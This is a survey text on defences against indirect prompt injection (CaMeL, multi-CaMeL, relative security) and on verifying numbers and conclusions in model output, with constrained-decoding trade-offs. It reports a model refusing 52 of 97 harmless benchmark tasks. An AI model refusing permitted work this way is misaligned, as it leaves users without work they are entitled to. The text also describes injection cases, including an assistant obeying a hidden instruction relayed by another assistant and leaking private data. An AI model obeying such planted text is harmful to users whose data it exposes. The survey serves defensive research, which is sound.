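A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. A sentence in an email, a web page or a database comment can therefore act as an instruction, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. An attacker might use it to make an assistant send out private data or change a record. Developers can filter out such text, mark it as data or train models to ignore it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour and give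 no hard guarantee.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts what hidden instructions can affect even if a model obeys them. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the North's net sales for 2026-Q3 to the address in Ada Lind's last message. The planning model might write:

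```python
message = read_last_message(sender="Ada Lind")
address = extract(message, "reply address", EmailAddress)
figure = net_sales("North", "2026-Q3")
send_email(to=address, body=figure)
```

The system works as follows:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the message. It writes the whole program before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
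3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the message to a second model. This model has no tools and must return a value of the stated type, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels on the arguments and allows or blocks the call.

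If Ada's message contains a hidden instruction to send a customer list to a stranger, the program still has no step that does this, and the model that reads the message cannot add one. However, the message could supply the wrong address, and then only the policy can stop the email. A policy that accepts only addresses typed by the user would block the attack, but it would also block this legitimate request.

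### What CaMeL guarantees and what it leaves open

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The choice and order of tool calls must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new branch. The policies also limit which values may reach which tools, and this second guarantee depends on how well the policies are written.

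Both guarantees depend on the interpreter. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) showed that the interpreter can miss indirect influences on a value. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a message mentions a dispute. If the message does not mention one, the variable stays at "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the message determined its value.

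CaMeL also does not check whether data is true. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice with an attacker's bank account on it. The assistant follows the user's intended steps exactly and pays the wrong account, even though the invoice contains no hidden instruction. Similarly, a false refund in the sales table or a false statement in a planted document would end up in an answer. Tallam and Miller (2025) add in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL does not inspect the final output, so an attacker's text can also reach the user through a summary.

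A fixed plan can make an answer less faithful when a call fails. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw assistants ask for data on one machine or period and receive data on a similar one instead. Because the plan was already complete, the assistant could continue without noticing. If a table has no row for the South's sales in 2026-Q2, for example, a request for that figure might produce an answer based on 2026-Q3. To prevent this, the tool can return the region and quarter with every figure, and software can compare them with the request.

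The guarantee does not automatically extend to systems where assistants pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three assistants, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating assistant included retrieved text in its request to another assistant, which followed a hidden instruction in that text as if its user had written it and sent private data to an outsider. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends retrieved values through a separate channel that the receiving planner cannot read.

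Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each assistant protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but they warn that this doesn't show general resistance, citing a large competition in which attackers adapted their methods and succeeded against every leading model tested.

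### The cost in completed tasks

Tallam and Miller report that an early version of CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office and banking work. Peters-Gill and colleagues later measured the cost for newer models, using systems of several assistants and no attacks. One benchmark has 141 industrial maintenance tasks, but they excluded 29 that no assistant could complete as written, which left 112. The other adapts the 97 tasks in AgentDojo:

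| Model | Industrial, without CaMeL (%) | Industrial, with CaMeL (%) | AgentDojo tasks, without CaMeL (%) | AgentDojo tasks, with CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

GPT-5.5 lost the least on the industrial tasks, and the two strongest models lost far less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AgentDojo tasks. Claude Fable 5's AgentDojo scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. It may have recognised a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. Multi-CaMeL lowered scores on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

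Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary assistant that finds the South's refunds marked as unknown can then search the refund log, but a CaMeL assistant can do this only if its program already includes that step. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers added full descriptions of these formats.

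Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures don't show how policies affect task completion. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with policies on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, again without attacks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 49. Some of the rest failed because of poor plans, and the policies blocked others. Girrens and Wang measured the effect of strict checks more directly in their own system, which also settles the plan first. When they blocked untrusted data from reaching sensitive tools, the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

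In the same tests, the strict checks reduced successful attacks from four out of 949 (0.4%) to zero, but they also lost almost half of the completed tasks. The benefit seems small because the attacks relied on hidden instructions, which the fixed plan already contains well. The checks matter most against false values, such as the attacker's bank account, and the benchmark hardly tests those.

A stronger guarantee, called noninterference, would require that untrusted data have no influence on what the system does. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that this is too strong for useful assistants, because an assistant that answers from a document has to give a different answer when the document changes. Dongol instead compares the system with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real system is relatively secure if it leaks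 only what the comparison system would also leak.

This allows a simple design for a system that only answers questions. Dongol proves that relative security holds if software permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could misuse as soon as the model reads untrusted data. A computer has checked the proof, which assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single call and that the model follows these instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. Under this rule, the sales assistant could read Ada Lind's message and answer a question about it, but could not then send an email. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a less restrictive design, in which a model that has read untrusted data keeps its tools but can make only the calls that information-flow rules permit.

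## Putting a verified result into words

Even when a tool returns the right figure, a model that writes the sentence around it can attach the figure to the wrong quarter or choose a verb that the data contradicts. Designers can reduce this risk by having software insert the numbers, check them before display, or write the whole sentence.

### How a correct result becomes a false sentence

Suppose the database correctly returns gross sales in the North of 120 for 2026-Q2 and 150 for 2026-Q3. A model could write any of these sentences:

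| Sentence | Error |
|---|---|
| "Gross sales in the North fell to $150,000 in 2026-Q3." | They rose from $120,000 |
| "Net sales in the North were $150,000 in 2026-Q3." | 150 is the gross figure |
| "Gross sales in the North were $150,000 in 2026-Q2." | 150 belongs to the next quarter |
| "Gross sales in the North were $150 million in 2026-Q3." | The table is in thousands |

The digits are right in all four. Current models seldom miscopy digits, but they often misstate what the numbers refer to. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents answer 540 questions from US company filings. The agents' numbers matched the cited source in 95% to 99% of the claims that software could score. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% had a number that matched the source but referred to the wrong company, concept, period, unit or group. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported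 that a group of investment firms held 256 shares of a company, but that was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

The agents in that study also searched for the data, so some of these errors arose before the wording step. The category includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, and without those cases the share falls to between 54% and 72%.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in research papers written by AI agents. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Software that only tests whether a number occurs somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

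Words that describe a trend can be wrong too. In an example from *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a model received a series of yearly values and wrote that they had "increased steadily", although they dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. The model may also receive only part of the result. In Rao and colleagues' system for the Chicago crime data, the model that writes the answer receives only the first ten rows, so it has to describe any longer result from an incomplete list.

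The main designs differ in how much of the sentence the model writes:

| Design | Who writes the words | Who supplies the numbers | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | The model | The model | Any of those above |
| Symbolic references | The model | Software, from a field the model names | False words, a reference to the wrong field, numbers typed without a reference |
| Checked numbers | The model | The model, and software compares them with a record | False words, a tag for the wrong record |
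| Fixed template | The designer | Software | Mistakes in the template, a result that answers the wrong question |

### References that software fills in

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, proposed SymGen, in which the model writes the name of a data field where a number should go. For the sales table, it might write:

```
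Net sales in the North were {{ north.q3.gross - north.q3.refunds }} thousand dollars in 2026-Q3.
```

A parser then replaces the expression in brackets with 105. The reader can hover over the number to see which fields it came from. As long as the parser works, any number inserted this way equals the value of its expression.

The model can still type a number without a reference. A designer with access to the model's token scores could prevent this by masking digits everywhere outside the brackets, though the model could still write words such as "doubled". If a reference names a field that does not exist, SymGen prints "undefined". A system that fails closed would withhold the answer instead.

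Three of the researchers checked whether the references in 20 summaries of basketball games pointed to the right fields. More than 99.5% were correct for each model they tried, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also tried adding references afterwards, by searching the finished text for values that occur in the data. Only 35% to 46% of those references were correct, because many fields in a table of basketball statistics hold the same number. A number's source is therefore much easier to record while the model is writing than to reconstruct later.

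The researchers then asked 60 people to judge whether summaries agreed with the data. They had put one wrong number in some of the summaries by swapping a reference for another with a similar value. With the references visible, people took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding errors. All the planted errors were wrong values, so the study did not test whether readers would notice a false verb next to a correct, linked number. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a reference can be wrong.

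### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a stricter protocol, in which software checks every number just before the reader sees it. The source data arrives as claim records. Each one has an identifier, an indicator, an entity, a time, a value, a unit and metadata such as the version of the dataset. For the sales table, a record might be:

```json
{
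  "claim_id": "c17",
  "indicator": "gross_sales",
  "entity": "North",
  "time": "2026-Q3",
  "value": 150,
  "unit": "thousand USD",
  "metadata": {"table_version": "2026-10-02"}
}
```

The prompt tells the model to put each number in a tag that names its record:

```
Gross sales in the North were <claim id="c17">150</claim> thousand dollars in 2026-Q3.
```

The renderer, the software that displays the answer, looks up the record and compares the two values under a matching policy. If *v* is the number in the text and *v\** the value in the record, the policy can allow one or more of these comparisons:

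| Comparison | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | *v* = *v\** |
| Rounded to *d* decimal places | round(*v*) = round(*v\**), both to *d* places |
| Scaled | *v* × *s* = *v\** for a permitted scale *s*, such as 1,000 for "thousand" |
| Approximate | *v* is within a set margin of *v\**, and the tagged text includes a word such as "about" |

A number that passes gets a visible mark. One that fails gets a warning, and one without a tag appears with neither.

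Solatorio proves four main properties of this arrangement. All of them follow from how the renderer assigns the mark, so they hold for any model:

- **Soundness:** Every number marked as verified matches a record under the policy, because the renderer adds the mark only after it has found the match.
- **Completeness:** If the model tags a number with an existing record and the number satisfies the policy, the number always gets the mark. The comparison is deterministic, so it can't pass one day and fail the next.
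- **Fail-closed behaviour:** A number with no tag, with an unknown identifier or with a value that does not match stays unverified, because that is the default.
- **Monotonicity:** Loosening the policy never removes a mark, and tightening it never adds one. A looser policy permits every match that the stricter one permits, and possibly more.

The model also can't give a number the verified mark by typing "verified" or a tick, because the renderer ignores such text when it sets a number's status. A reader might still mistake a typed tick for the real mark, so the interface should remove such characters or use a mark that text can't imitate.

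The renderer and the code that creates the records are trusted components, and the policy for comparing numbers matters just as much. Solatorio's example of a small but damaging error is an answer that gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. A policy that rounds both the displayed number and the record's value to whole numbers would mark that 6 as verified, and would even verify 6.4. A safer policy would round only the record's value and require the displayed number to equal the result. At the other extreme, Solatorio's demonstration used the exact policy, and the renderer put a warning on 5.69 because the record held 5.69201612823412.

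The four properties don't require the model to tag any numbers. If it tags none, all four still hold, but the reader gets no verified figures. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged numbers reasonably often but gives no rates.

The protocol doesn't yet cover values calculated from several records, such as ratios and totals. For example, net sales of 105 would have no record if the database supplied only gross sales and refunds. A designer can avoid this gap by having the execution step create a record for each result it computes, with the query in its metadata.

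### A verified number in a false sentence

Suppose the model writes "Revenue in the North fell to 150 in the third quarter" and tags 150 with record c17. The number matches, so the renderer marks it as verified, but revenue actually rose to 150 from 120. Zhu and colleagues examined 350 statements that gave the direction of a change and had passed their number check, and 20 of them gave the wrong direction.

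The tag can also name the wrong record. If the model writes "Gross sales in the North were 120 in 2026-Q3" and tags the number with the record for 2026-Q2, the number passes again. The renderer checks 120 against the record but doesn't check the record against "2026-Q3". Similarly, the unit in Solatorio's sample prompt is outside the tag, so a mark on the 150 in "150 million dollars" would not cover the word "million".

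The renderer could print the record's description beside the number, as in "120 (gross sales, North, 2026-Q2)", so that a careful reader would see the contradiction. Software could also fill in the quarter, region and unit from the same record as the number. These details would then match the number, but the model would still choose the verb.

Some systems check more than the numbers. Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, tested this on explanations of credit card recommendations. An optimisation program chose the cards, and a model explained the choice. With each claim, the model had to list the evidence, names and numbers it had used and state what type of claim it was making. Software then applied four rules:

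1. The evidence exists.
2. Every name is on the list of permitted names.
3. Every number appears somewhere in the evidence.
4. The evidence suits the type of claim, so that a comparison, for example, cites the result of a comparison.

The model got one chance to repair claims that failed, and the software dropped any that failed again.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the number rule only once in 150 explanations after the repair step, but 841 of its claims still cited the wrong type of evidence. The software passed 54.3% of the model's claims. Gupta warns that a rejected claim is not necessarily false. For instance, the number rule compares text exactly, so it rejects 2400.0 when the evidence has 2400.00.

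An accepted claim is not necessarily true either. The software checks only the model's list, so it misses any number or name that appears in the sentence but not in the list. The number rule also accepts a figure from any part of the evidence, and this kind of test let most misattributed numbers through in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker for text without tags. It uses the surrounding words to infer which result a number should come from. Of the 85 numbers it certified, human reviewers could trace 78 to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also traceable. The checker is useful for deciding what a person should review first, but it doesn't guarantee that a certified number comes from the right source.

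### Fixed templates

A template removes the model from the wording step. The designer writes the sentence in advance, and software chooses among permitted phrases and fills in the values:

```python
if old is None or new is None:
    print(f"The change in gross sales in the {region} is not available.")
else:
    phrase = "rose to" if new > old else "fell to" if new < old else "stayed at"
    print(f"Gross sales in the {region} {phrase} ${new},000 in {quarter}.")
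```

With an old value of 120 and a new value of 150, the template can only print "rose to". The verb is as reliable as the numbers, provided that the region, quarter and new value come from the same record and the old value comes from the quarter before. The template itself must now be trusted too, because if the designer forgot the ",000", every answer would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

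Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that carefully written templates can give strict guarantees against hallucination, but take a lot of manual work, suit only one domain and may sound robotic. Language models can reduce the work by writing the rules in advance. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had models write and test a Python program that turns facts from a knowledge graph into sentences. The finished program runs without any model.

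Six language-processing experts checked 100 of the program's outputs and found no hallucinations. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to write the sentences directly, added unsupported facts in 5% of cases and made smaller errors, such as misspelt names, in 7%. Both left out facts in 6% of cases. Finding no hallucinations in 100 outputs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. A language model judging the whole test set flagged unsupported additions in 2.9% of the program's outputs.

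The program performed worse on unusual data. When the researchers swapped the names in the facts, the judge rated 52% of its sentences as grammatical, compared with 82% for Llama. The program also failed on some dates in unfamiliar formats.

Rules written by a model can be wrong. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), human reviewers found several hallucinations in the output of such rules. But a person can correct a rule once, which fixes every later answer that uses it. Two software engineers who worked with Lango and Dušek's program needed about ten seconds to find the line that had produced a given word, and usually less than five minutes to fix an omission.

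Templates do not correct a wrong query. *FACTS* (2025) describes a system that fills templates with the results of database queries. Human reviewers found that its wording matched the results more often than the results were correct.

Software can also generate explanations without a model. *Moxia* (Bruno, 2026) describes a system for mathematics problems in which a model at most rewrites the problem in a fixed format. Ordinary code then solves the problem and records each step. Other code turns those steps into prose, so the explanation can't include a step that the first code did not take.

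On 5,000 test problems, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly, abstained on 220 and gave no wrong answers. Bruno built its solving routines around the types of problem in this test, so the result does not show how well Moxia would handle new types. In public use, a user asked an earlier version for the probability of rolling more than 4 with a die. The code did not recognise the condition, counted no matching outcomes and returned 0 instead of 1/3. An explanation drawn from those steps would have described the calculation faithfully and still been wrong. The code now abstains when it does not recognise a condition.

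### Printing the conclusion from the verdict

Some results are verdicts instead of numbers. For example, a logic solver can prove that the company's refund rule requires a manager to review the North, and a certificate can confirm the proof. If a model then writes "no review is required", the certificate doesn't help the reader.

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, study this step mathematically. They describe a system as a chain:

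question → formula → verdict and certificate → checked verdict *v* → answer *a*

A model writes the formula and the answer, and software performs the other steps. The function ρ turns a verdict into the conclusion it implies. For the North, the verdict "unsatisfiable" means that the premises rule out skipping the review, so ρ(*v*) is "a manager must review the North".

The model's answer may both repeat the verdict and state a conclusion, and either can be wrong. Software can compare these with each other or with the real verdict:

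| Answer when the real verdict is "unsatisfiable" | Repeated verdict against real verdict | Conclusion against repeated verdict | Conclusion against real verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so a manager must review the North." | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Unsatisfiable, so no review is required." | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| "Satisfiable, so no review is required." | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

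Huang and Deng prove that only the comparison in the last column catches every reversed conclusion without rejecting any faithful one. A check that doesn't use the conclusion can't distinguish the first two answers, so it must accept both or reject both. If a check doesn't use the real verdict, it can't tell the third answer from a faithful report of the opposite verdict.

The theorem assumes that software can read the conclusion. In the experiments, the models had to end with a fixed line stating it, but the explanation above such a line could still contradict it. Extracting a conclusion from ordinary prose is harder.

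Software has to compute ρ(*v*) to check the conclusion. Huang and Deng's second theorem is that a perfect check is possible if and only if a perfect correction is, because software that can compute the right conclusion can also print it. They therefore propose printing ρ(*v*) and ignoring whatever conclusion the model wrote. The reader gets the right answer whenever the formula represents the question correctly and the verdict is correct.

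Huang and Deng tested five small open-weight models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, on short logic formulas. Under neutral conditions, the models reversed the conclusion in only four of 240 cases, all from Llama-3.1-8B. When hidden text in the input pushed them towards the opposite conclusion, they reversed it in 61% of cases, and a stricter prompt reduced this to 14%. Keeping hostile text away from the model would also help, but a conclusion that is printed directly, instead of being worded by the model, doesn't depend on that.

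A user can cause reversals without meaning to. In a separate test, the prompt included a user's claim to have worked out the opposite answer by hand. Llama then contradicted the verified verdict in 62% of cases, Qwen-2.5-14B in 23% and Gemma-3-12B in 17%, while gpt-oss-20B never did. The fifth model timed out. Larger models may do this less often, but the study included none of the leading commercial ones.

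The remedy works only when a fixed rule gives the right answer for every result the system can return. For example, software can answer "Did net sales in the North fall between 2026-Q2 and 2026-Q3?" by comparing 110 with 105 and printing "yes". The solver cannot decide whether a manager must review the South, so the rule also needs a third sentence for that outcome, such as "The data does not settle this."

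The question "Why did net sales fall?" does not meet the condition. The table shows that refunds rose from 10 to 45, but it does not record why customers returned more goods, so no rule can derive the reason from the result. Software therefore has nothing to compare the model's explanation with and cannot detect or correct a false one.

Software cannot compute an answer to "Was it a disappointing quarter?" until someone defines "disappointing". If the company defines it as a fall of more than 4% in net sales, software can calculate the change of −4.5% and print "yes". For questions that no such definition can settle, a designer can print the figures from a template and let the model add an explanation below, clearly labelled as unverified.

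## What the restrictions cost in accuracy, coverage and speed

A restriction that rules out errors can also worsen a model's reasoning, leave questions unanswered or slow the system down. Researchers have debated the loss of accuracy since 2024, and their results now largely explain when it occurs.

### The original claim and the reply

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON or a similar format. The researchers tested five models on school mathematics, tracking shuffled objects and joining the last letters of several words. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy more. On classification tasks, which involve picking from a fixed list, models did about as well in JSON mode as in free text, and sometimes better.

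Part of the loss arose because GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field on the last-letter task, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. A schema that puts the reasoning first prevents this. In tests by Tam and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini with an enforced schema scored 91.7% on the mathematics task, compared with 94.6% in free text, and 86.1% on the last-letter task, compared with 83.1% in free text.

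Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 on the blog of .txt, a company that makes structured-output software. Kurt used the same datasets and found that structured output improved the results, according to a summary in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Kurt blamed the earlier finding on prompts that were not comparable across formats.

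### Separating the prompt from the mask

A system that enforces JSON usually asks for the format in the prompt and also masks tokens that would break it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the two effects separately. They tested six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four commercial ones. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the tasks were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. They compared free-text answers with answers to a prompt that asked for the format, then kept that prompt and added masking.

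On the reasoning tasks, the prompt alone lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of these showed it without masking. Methods such as grammar-aligned decoding correct only the distortion that masking causes, so they can recover only the smaller part of the loss.

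The formatted answers were shorter than the free ones in 71% of cases. Correct answers most often became wrong when the formatted text was much shorter or much longer than the free text, whether or not masking was used. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that asking for a format changes how much reasoning the model writes out.

Most of the commercial models lost nothing. The table gives the average change on the three reasoning tasks, in percentage points:

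| Model | Accuracy in free text (%) | Format requested in the prompt only | JSON enforced by masking | Other three formats enforced by masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −3.3 | −9.6 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −21.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 | Not offered |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 | Not offered |

The exception is gpt-5.4-nano under grammars for formats other than JSON. With an XML grammar, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59.4 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older gpt-5-nano scored 86.7% on a prompt where gpt-5.4-nano scored 29.5%. Lee and colleagues think that the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other formats. A designer who writes a grammar for a query language or a set of tags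 should therefore test it on the exact model that will use it, even if that model handles JSON well.

### Why studies of masking disagree

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, conclude that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof takes the model's reasoning as given and considers the correct answer *Y\**, which has *T* tokens. If *Zₜ* is the share of the model's probability that falls on permitted tokens at step *t* of that answer, then:

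P_masked(*Y\**) = P(*Y\**) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z_T*) ≥ P(*Y\**)

If the grammar accepts *Y\**, the inequality holds because no *Zₜ* exceeds 1. In tests on open-weight models, masking consistently matched or beat free decoding with the same prompt. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came when the grammar also encoded knowledge about the answer, for example by requiring exactly four letters when the question listed four names.

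The proof does not limit how much more likely a wrong answer can become. In the earlier example of the South's unknown refunds, masking raises the probability of the correct output, "not available", from 9% to 10%, as the theorem requires, but it also raises the probability of the false output "90" from 0.9% to 90%.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if software cannot extract it in the required format, so masking gets credit for making answers readable. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from malformed outputs, which gives masking less credit. A system that fails closed abstains when an output is malformed, but it still passes well-formed false answers to the reader.

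*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured the trade-off between valid outputs and correct answers in three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were well-formed but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

In another of Ray's tests, a small Qwen model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. The share of correct entries was 91.5% without masking and 48.0% with it. All the outputs were valid in both cases, so a team that monitored only validity would have missed the drop. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A correct mask changes nothing when the grammar already accepts what the model would have written. A drop this large therefore suggests that the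 two set-ups also differed in some other way, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the fields or the spacing the grammar allowed.

### Small schemas and spare capacity

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the loss depends on how close a model is to the limit of its ability. Fan did not test token-level masking by a grammar but asked for JSON in the prompt or used the providers' own JSON and tool-calling modes. On 100 hard mathematics problems, the schemas ranged from a single answer field to a long form that also asked for a restatement of the problem, a difficulty estimate, known values, numbered steps and a verification:

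| Model | Free text (%) | Answer only (%) | Reasoning, then answer (%) | Approach and steps, then answer (%) | Long form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

The short schema with one reasoning field barely reduced accuracy, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that Haiku 4.5 loses no accuracy under simple schemas. The answer-only schema severely reduced GPT-4o's accuracy because it left no space for reasoning.

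The long form hurt the weaker models for different reasons. Nearly half of Haiku's responses hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. In a separate run, raising the limit to 8,192 increased its accuracy from 52.5% to 84.0%, close to the 88.7% it reached in free text. The same change barely helped GPT-4o-mini, which had not been hitting the limit. Fan attributes its loss to formatting and reasoning competing for the model's limited capacity. An equally detailed prompt that asked for ordinary prose lowered accuracy much less, so the length of the instructions was not the main cause.

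Sonnet's resilience is less certain than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the long-form test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan suspects the provider changed its service. The evidence on stronger models is also limited. Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, but that is a difference of seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance.

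Yuan and colleagues found that output format had little effect on GPT-4o. They tested eight tasks in three data formats (JSON, XML and YAML), counted each of the 24 combinations at two thresholds of statistical significance, and reported no causal effect in 43 of the 48 resulting scenarios. At the looser threshold, the format mattered in three combinations and improved the results in one of them. But a real difference can fail to reach significance. On a task about computer operations, accuracy was 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and this counted as no effect. In the main experiments, they requested the formats only in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about masking. Smaller models were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 cases.

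A designer can expect little or no loss with a capable model and a short schema that puts reasoning before the answer. The risk is highest with small models, answer-only schemas, long forms and unusual grammars. Format can also matter when a model extracts facts from text. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) found that changing only the format sometimes shifted F1 by more than 40%, and that no format was always best.

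Structured output can also make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models open questions such as "Name a tree" and found that they gave common answers somewhat more often in a structured format than in prose. The effect was small on average, but it could matter for a system that samples several database queries to check whether a question is ambiguous.

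### Reasoning first and constraining the answer

A designer can let the model reason in free text and apply the grammar only to the answer. For net sales in the North, the output might be:

```
Gross sales were 150 and refunds were 45, so net sales were 105.
{"net_sales": 105}
```

This helps for a theoretical reason. As Lee and colleagues recount, Banerjee and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper on CRANE that a grammar with finitely many outputs and no room for reasoning limits a model to problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, a class called TC⁰. A model performs a fixed number of processing steps for each token, so a long calculation needs intermediate tokens to hold its partial results.

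CRANE switches the grammar on and off at markers in the text. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) lets the model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the software constrains the rest. In two-pass generation, the model first answers without being given a format, and a second request converts that answer into the required format. Models with a built-in thinking mode can reason first and then give the formatted answer in a single request.

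Lee and colleagues compared two of these remedies, two-pass generation and thinking, with ordinary formatted output across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Two-pass generation significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Thinking improved accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. On writing tasks, two-pass generation recovered part of the lost quality, but thinking did not reliably help.

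Letting a model reason freely before it answers weakens the format guarantee slightly, because a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning gives no answer. Štulc and Drchal point out that some models may also skip the reasoning and answer immediately. If the software applies the constraints only after the reasoning ends, the whole answer would then be unconstrained. To prevent this, the software has to restrict the first token to either the start of the reasoning or a valid start of the answer.

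The free text has not been checked, so a system should not display it as part of a verified answer. The second pass can also introduce errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. A designer can reduce this risk by having software compare the figures in the two versions.

### Training a model for its grammar

Training can instead teach the model to prefer good answers within the grammar. In Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, a copy of the model writes four candidate answers to each training input under the grammar, and the original model scores them. No one has to supply correct answers. For an input *x* and a candidate *y*, the score is:

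r(x, y) = (1 − λ) · R_direct / σ_direct + λ · R_reverse / σ_reverse

R_direct is the average log-probability of the candidate's tokens given the input, calculated without the mask, so a valid but unnatural answer gets a low score. R_reverse is the average log-probability of the input's tokens given the candidate, which favours answers that preserve information from the input. The two σ values put the terms on a common scale, and λ sets their weights. Training then raises the probability of candidates that score higher than the others.

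Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts and finding names in text. Training with both terms raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary masking that always picks the likeliest permitted token. Both terms were necessary, because with either one alone, the smallest model classified abstracts worse than before training.

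The training did not always beat beam search, which runs at the time of the request, keeping several partial answers and continuing the most likely. On finding names, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with beam search, while the trained model scored 78.7 without it. Neither term in the training objective measures whether an answer is true to its source, so the training raises the success rate but adds no guarantee. A designer also has to repeat the training whenever the grammar changes.

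### Questions that a restricted system cannot answer

Some questions have no answer that a given design can produce, however good the model is:

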